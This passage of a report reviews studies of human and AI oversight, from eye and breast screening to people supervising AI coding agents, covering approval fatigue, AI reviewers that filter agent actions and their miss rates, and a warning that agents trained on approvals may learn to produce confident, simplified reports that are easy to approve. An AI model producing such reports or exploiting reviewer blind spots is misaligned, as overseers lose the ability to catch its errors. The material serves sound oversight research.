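| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.6–100% of 492 | 0 or 1 of 2 |

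The difference comes partly from how the specialists worked and partly from the rule. If the AI and the first specialist both pass a diseased eye, nobody arbitrates and the miss goes uncorrected. If the first specialist flags the eye, a second arbitrates, and the AI's miss is corrected only if the second flags it too. The same rule applies to false alarms, but these specialists rarely raised false alarms, so they seldom shared the AI's.

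Suppose the AI and two specialists decide by majority vote, and each specialist independently catches 70% of the AI's misses. Both specialists must catch a miss to outvote the AI, so they correct 49% of its misses. If either could send a patient for tests without the other's agreement, they would catch 91%, but more healthy people would be tested too. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid misses should therefore not settle disagreements by majority vote.

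The choice of human partner mattered most for macular degeneration, on which the specialists often disagreed. The disease appeared in 14.2% of the photographs, but one specialist flagged 17.4% and another only 7.8%. With the AI, the two pairs of specialists that included the one who flagged most found 92% and 95% of the diseased eyes. The third pair found 84% with the AI, about the same as the three specialists without it (85%), so an arbitrator who is reluctant to flag disease can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive AI.

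These figures describe a vote between recorded opinions. Real arbitrators look again and talk to each other, which might correct more mistakes or spread them. Basing the correct answers on the specialists' own judgments favoured the humans. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

### Applying the results to other decisions

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, notes that only one randomised trial in breast screening has shown increased detection, in one country and with one AI system. It advises programmes to validate an AI locally before they use it. The eye study shows the need for local validation. Its designers had set the AI to catch 99% of diseased eyes on earlier data, but it caught only 93% for two of the three diseases.

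In screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that the readers can find, and many kinds of bad decision are similarly rare. Unlike tumours, though, people who forge payslips adapt to get past an AI. If a bank copied MASAI and gave low-risk files a single reader, forgers would eventually learn which files to imitate.

Decisions about mammograms can also wait. Radiologists work through their lists quickly, but a panel can discuss a disputed case days later without harm. This made the extra discussions in Stockholm feasible. There would be no time for them if a payment had to go out within the hour.

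Trial results take years, however, and companies keep changing their products in the meantime. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026. The AI models in PRAIM changed three times during the study. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one and found that the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. A hospital that installs the newer version will send a different set of women to double reading than the trial did.

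The image-reading AIs in these trials also scored each scan independently of which radiologist read it and what she thought of it. A language model that has seen its partner's opinion may repeat it, as GPT-4 did with the physicians' diagnoses. A trial of such a model would therefore need to control what the model sees as strictly as what the human sees.

These programmes had practised double reading for years before they introduced AI. They already had rules for handling disagreements and panels to settle them, and the Stockholm radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. A bank that has always assigned one officer to each file would have to put all of this in place along with the AI.

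The bank could still use the Stockholm design to find out which division of work suits it. For a few months, two officers and the AI would each judge the same offers without seeing the others' opinions, and a panel would examine every offer that any of them flagged. The bank could then calculate how well each combination of the three would have done. It would also have to check a sample of the offers that none of them flagged.

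## Studies of people supervising AI agents

Screening programmes eventually learn which women had cancer, but a person who supervises an AI agent may never learn that it did a job wrongly. In most of the studies below, one person oversees an agent by checking its work. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI have also added a second AI that reviews the agent's actions and decides which ones the person sees. This is close to joint oversight, but the person no longer sees most of the decisions.

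### Checks that could not expose the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write six short programs with a coding agent. All of them knew at least basic Python, a programming language. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They also had to run a set of automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functions. Each participant received two programs of each kind:

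- a correct program;
- a program with a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks;
- a program that visibly failed the checks, with a comment pointing to the problem.

The researchers distinguished three meanings of oversight, which gave very different pictures of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result.

| Kind of oversight | What it means | Result on the silent-defect tasks |
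|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they have checked | In 34 of the 43 tasks they got wrong, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly do to check, such as reading code or running tests | In 65 of 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks |
| Effective | Whether people find and fix the defect | They fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%) |

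In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed it.

The 71 attempts ended as follows:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
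| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most failures therefore happened because participants kept checking but never produced the evidence they needed. Similarly, rereading an AI's summary three times won't help a loan officer find a mistake that is visible only in the contract.

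Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect, averaging just over 4 whether they had or not. Their ratings of how thorough they had been were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8), although some of that time presumably went into repairing the program. They spent a larger share of their time on those tasks without typing, so an organisation that measured care by counting clicks could mistake careful reading for idleness.

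After the first three tasks, participants saw their results. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They made additional checks about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the evidence better. Some may also have begun to expect a trap, as one participant said.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed such a failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people had tasks in that second order, so this finding is tentative and worth testing in a larger study.

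The overall success rate of 39% would not carry over to other work, because the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The programs were short and nothing depended on them. No group checked code written by a human programmer, so the study cannot show whether defects in such code would have been easier to find.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) looked at how specialists decide what counts as evidence of an error. For the research institute Data & Society, they did fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests whether AI agents can carry out routine analyses. They describe three practices, each with its own limits.

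*Auditing* means reviewing the work afterwards. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its figures were close enough to the right answer to pass, but the scientists who checked its method found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so a check of the result alone would have missed the mistake.

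Such reviews take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Such reviews also come too late to prevent irreversible actions.

*Monitoring* means watching while the agent works. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they do not, something has gone wrong. But the graph can still look plausible when the agent has shifted every label by one video frame. A cue like this takes less attention to follow because it shows only part of the work, but it can miss errors elsewhere. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the fieldwork provides little evidence about live supervision at full speed.

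*Steering* means setting limits and giving instructions beforehand. The scientists disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions left the agent to guess the method, while very detailed ones required the scientists to do much of the thinking first, which other users might be unable or unwilling to do. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

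A bank whose agent moves customer records to a new system could combine all three. It could forbid the agent to delete the old records, display the number of records in each system, and compare a sample of old and new records afterwards. The sample is necessary because the totals would match even if the agent had assigned every address to the wrong customer.

Passi and Singh argue that a stop button is of little use to people who do not know what the agent has done. They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers to give overseers the time and authority to act. Research from one laboratory can show how such oversight failures happen but not how common they are.

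Overseers also choose what to check based on what makes the work bearable. In the workshops where people checked an AI's grading of student answers, Faas and colleagues found that instead of checking every answer, participants preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline grades, or choose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing easy, enjoyable tests may keep people motivated, but it doesn't direct them to the errors.

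The workshop participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues used these wishes to develop twelve considerations for designing displays. The researchers did not test whether such displays help people catch more errors, and the AI was a grading system, not an agent.

### Approval fatigue

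Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for the software company Cursor, warns that people stop reading carefully after enough of these requests, which is known as *approval fatigue*. The usage figures that follow are self-reported by companies that sell coding agents and have an interest in reducing interruptions.

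Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. When the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single commands by reflex, although it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably routine.

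An approval rate does not show whether the approvals were right. Suppose two engineers each receive 100 requests, three of them dangerous, and each approves 97. One may have stopped all three dangerous requests, while the other stopped three harmless ones. Nor does a high approval rate alone prove fatigue, since OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The high rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, as a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else.

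In a more informative test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the low rates may exaggerate the problem.

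Experienced users seem to let AI agents work without approvals more often, but also to interrupt them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the same data, reports that this share rises to over 40% with experience, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

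These users may have learned when to step in. But people who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Anthropic also notes, in text reposted by The Greek Courier, that Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting their settings as they get to know the product. These figures don't measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

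### AI reviewers that choose what reaches a person

OpenAI and Anthropic describe arrangements in which an agent does routine work within set limits and a separate AI reviews actions that go beyond them. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the reviewing AI answers requests that a person would otherwise answer.

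Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed within the limits and ran without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the AI reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
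| Refused and passed to the user | 3 |

The user makes three decisions instead of 720, so she can give each one far more attention. But like the loan officer who reads only flagged offers, she learns nothing about mistakes among the 713 approvals.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The two companies used different cases, so their results do not show which reviewer is better.

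Anthropic's reviewer checks actions in two steps, which reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. The quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions releases most of the harmless ones, but also some dangerous ones. OpenAI made a similar trade-off for an AI that reviews finished code, accepting somewhat more misses because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

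Anthropic also shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the reviewer to approve something it should refuse. This resembles hiding the first reader's opinion from the second. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

The experiment with paid testers provides an estimate of how much a person would add to an AI reviewer. The AI blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers blocked 143, only six of which the AI had allowed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the AI caught, but only 5% of those it missed. They had not seen the AI's verdicts, so complacency about the AI cannot explain the difference. One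 possible explanation is that the testers and the AI tended to miss the same kinds of commands, although six cases are very few.

A real user may add more than the testers did, because she knows what she meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A loan officer who tells an agent to tidy up the customer files knows whether that includes deleting old ones. The testers lacked much of this knowledge because they had no projects of their own at stake.

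Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with AI review. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not come from the reviewer. Anthropic made AI review the default for many users in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

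### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies now design agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. First, users get tired because they have to approve actions, follow a fast stream of information and anticipate harm while pursuing their own goals. Second, users lose skill as agents do more of the work, a danger Bainbridge warned of for plant operators. Third, if developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired person's quick approval counts as success. Agents may then learn to produce confident, simplified reports that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely.

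The evidence is strongest for the first step. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other uses of AI, including essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. *Looks Fine to Me* gives the second step mixed support. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, so skill probably matters, but people who often used agents did no worse than those who seldom did. The study found no sign of a gradual loss of skill, though a study of 36 people at one point in time could easily miss one. The third step is a warning about what training could do, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential.

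They propose several remedies to use together:

- *Reserve human approval for decisions that need judgement.* Software can check the rest, and the agent can present a finished unit of work for review instead of asking about each step.
- *Make people think before they approve.* The overseer records her own view first, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- *Measure the oversight.* The employer plants known errors and watches for reviews that get shorter while the work gets more complex.
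- *Protect skill and attention.* Overseers take breaks, change tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- *Remove reasons to approve.* The overseer should not benefit from an approval or have to meet a target for the amount of work she passes.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results to judge staff.

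One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. The improvement in the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can adapt if they learn which of their approvals were wrong, but most users of agents seldom get such feedback.

Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They would help, but a tired person may not read them and would still need a break. Mitchell and colleagues answer the last objection, that better-behaved agents will make human oversight unnecessary, by arguing that nobody has yet shown this and that training agents on human approval works only if the people giving it are alert.

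### Fewer and better-chosen checks

Suppose a bank's agent updates customer records and asks an officer for permission 360 times a day. At ten seconds per request, she spends an hour on approvals and can barely read them. In the same hour, she could make 12 checks of five minutes each. An AI reviewer could handle the other requests, and the bank could use her 12 checks for the following:

- actions that nobody can undo, before the agent carries them out;
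- cases that depend on what she meant by an instruction;
- finished batches of changes, which she compares with the original documents;
- a random sample of what the AI reviewer approved;
- planted errors.

A request for a person's approval has to come before an irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control". One of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected was a deletion that took about nine seconds, and a request after it would have been too late to prevent it.

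The officer has to check some of the results as well as approve the plan. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. But even a sensible plan can lead to a wrong answer, as it did for the agent with the recipe site.

The case for fewer checks is plausible, but these studies do not test it directly, because none of them randomly assigned some people many small approvals and others a few long ones. The bank could run this experiment, using the same agent and planted errors for both groups. It should count the errors each group stops before they cause harm, the sound actions each group blocks, and the time each group takes. If the officers with 12 checks catch no more errors than those with 360, having fewer checks has reduced interruptions but has not improved oversight.
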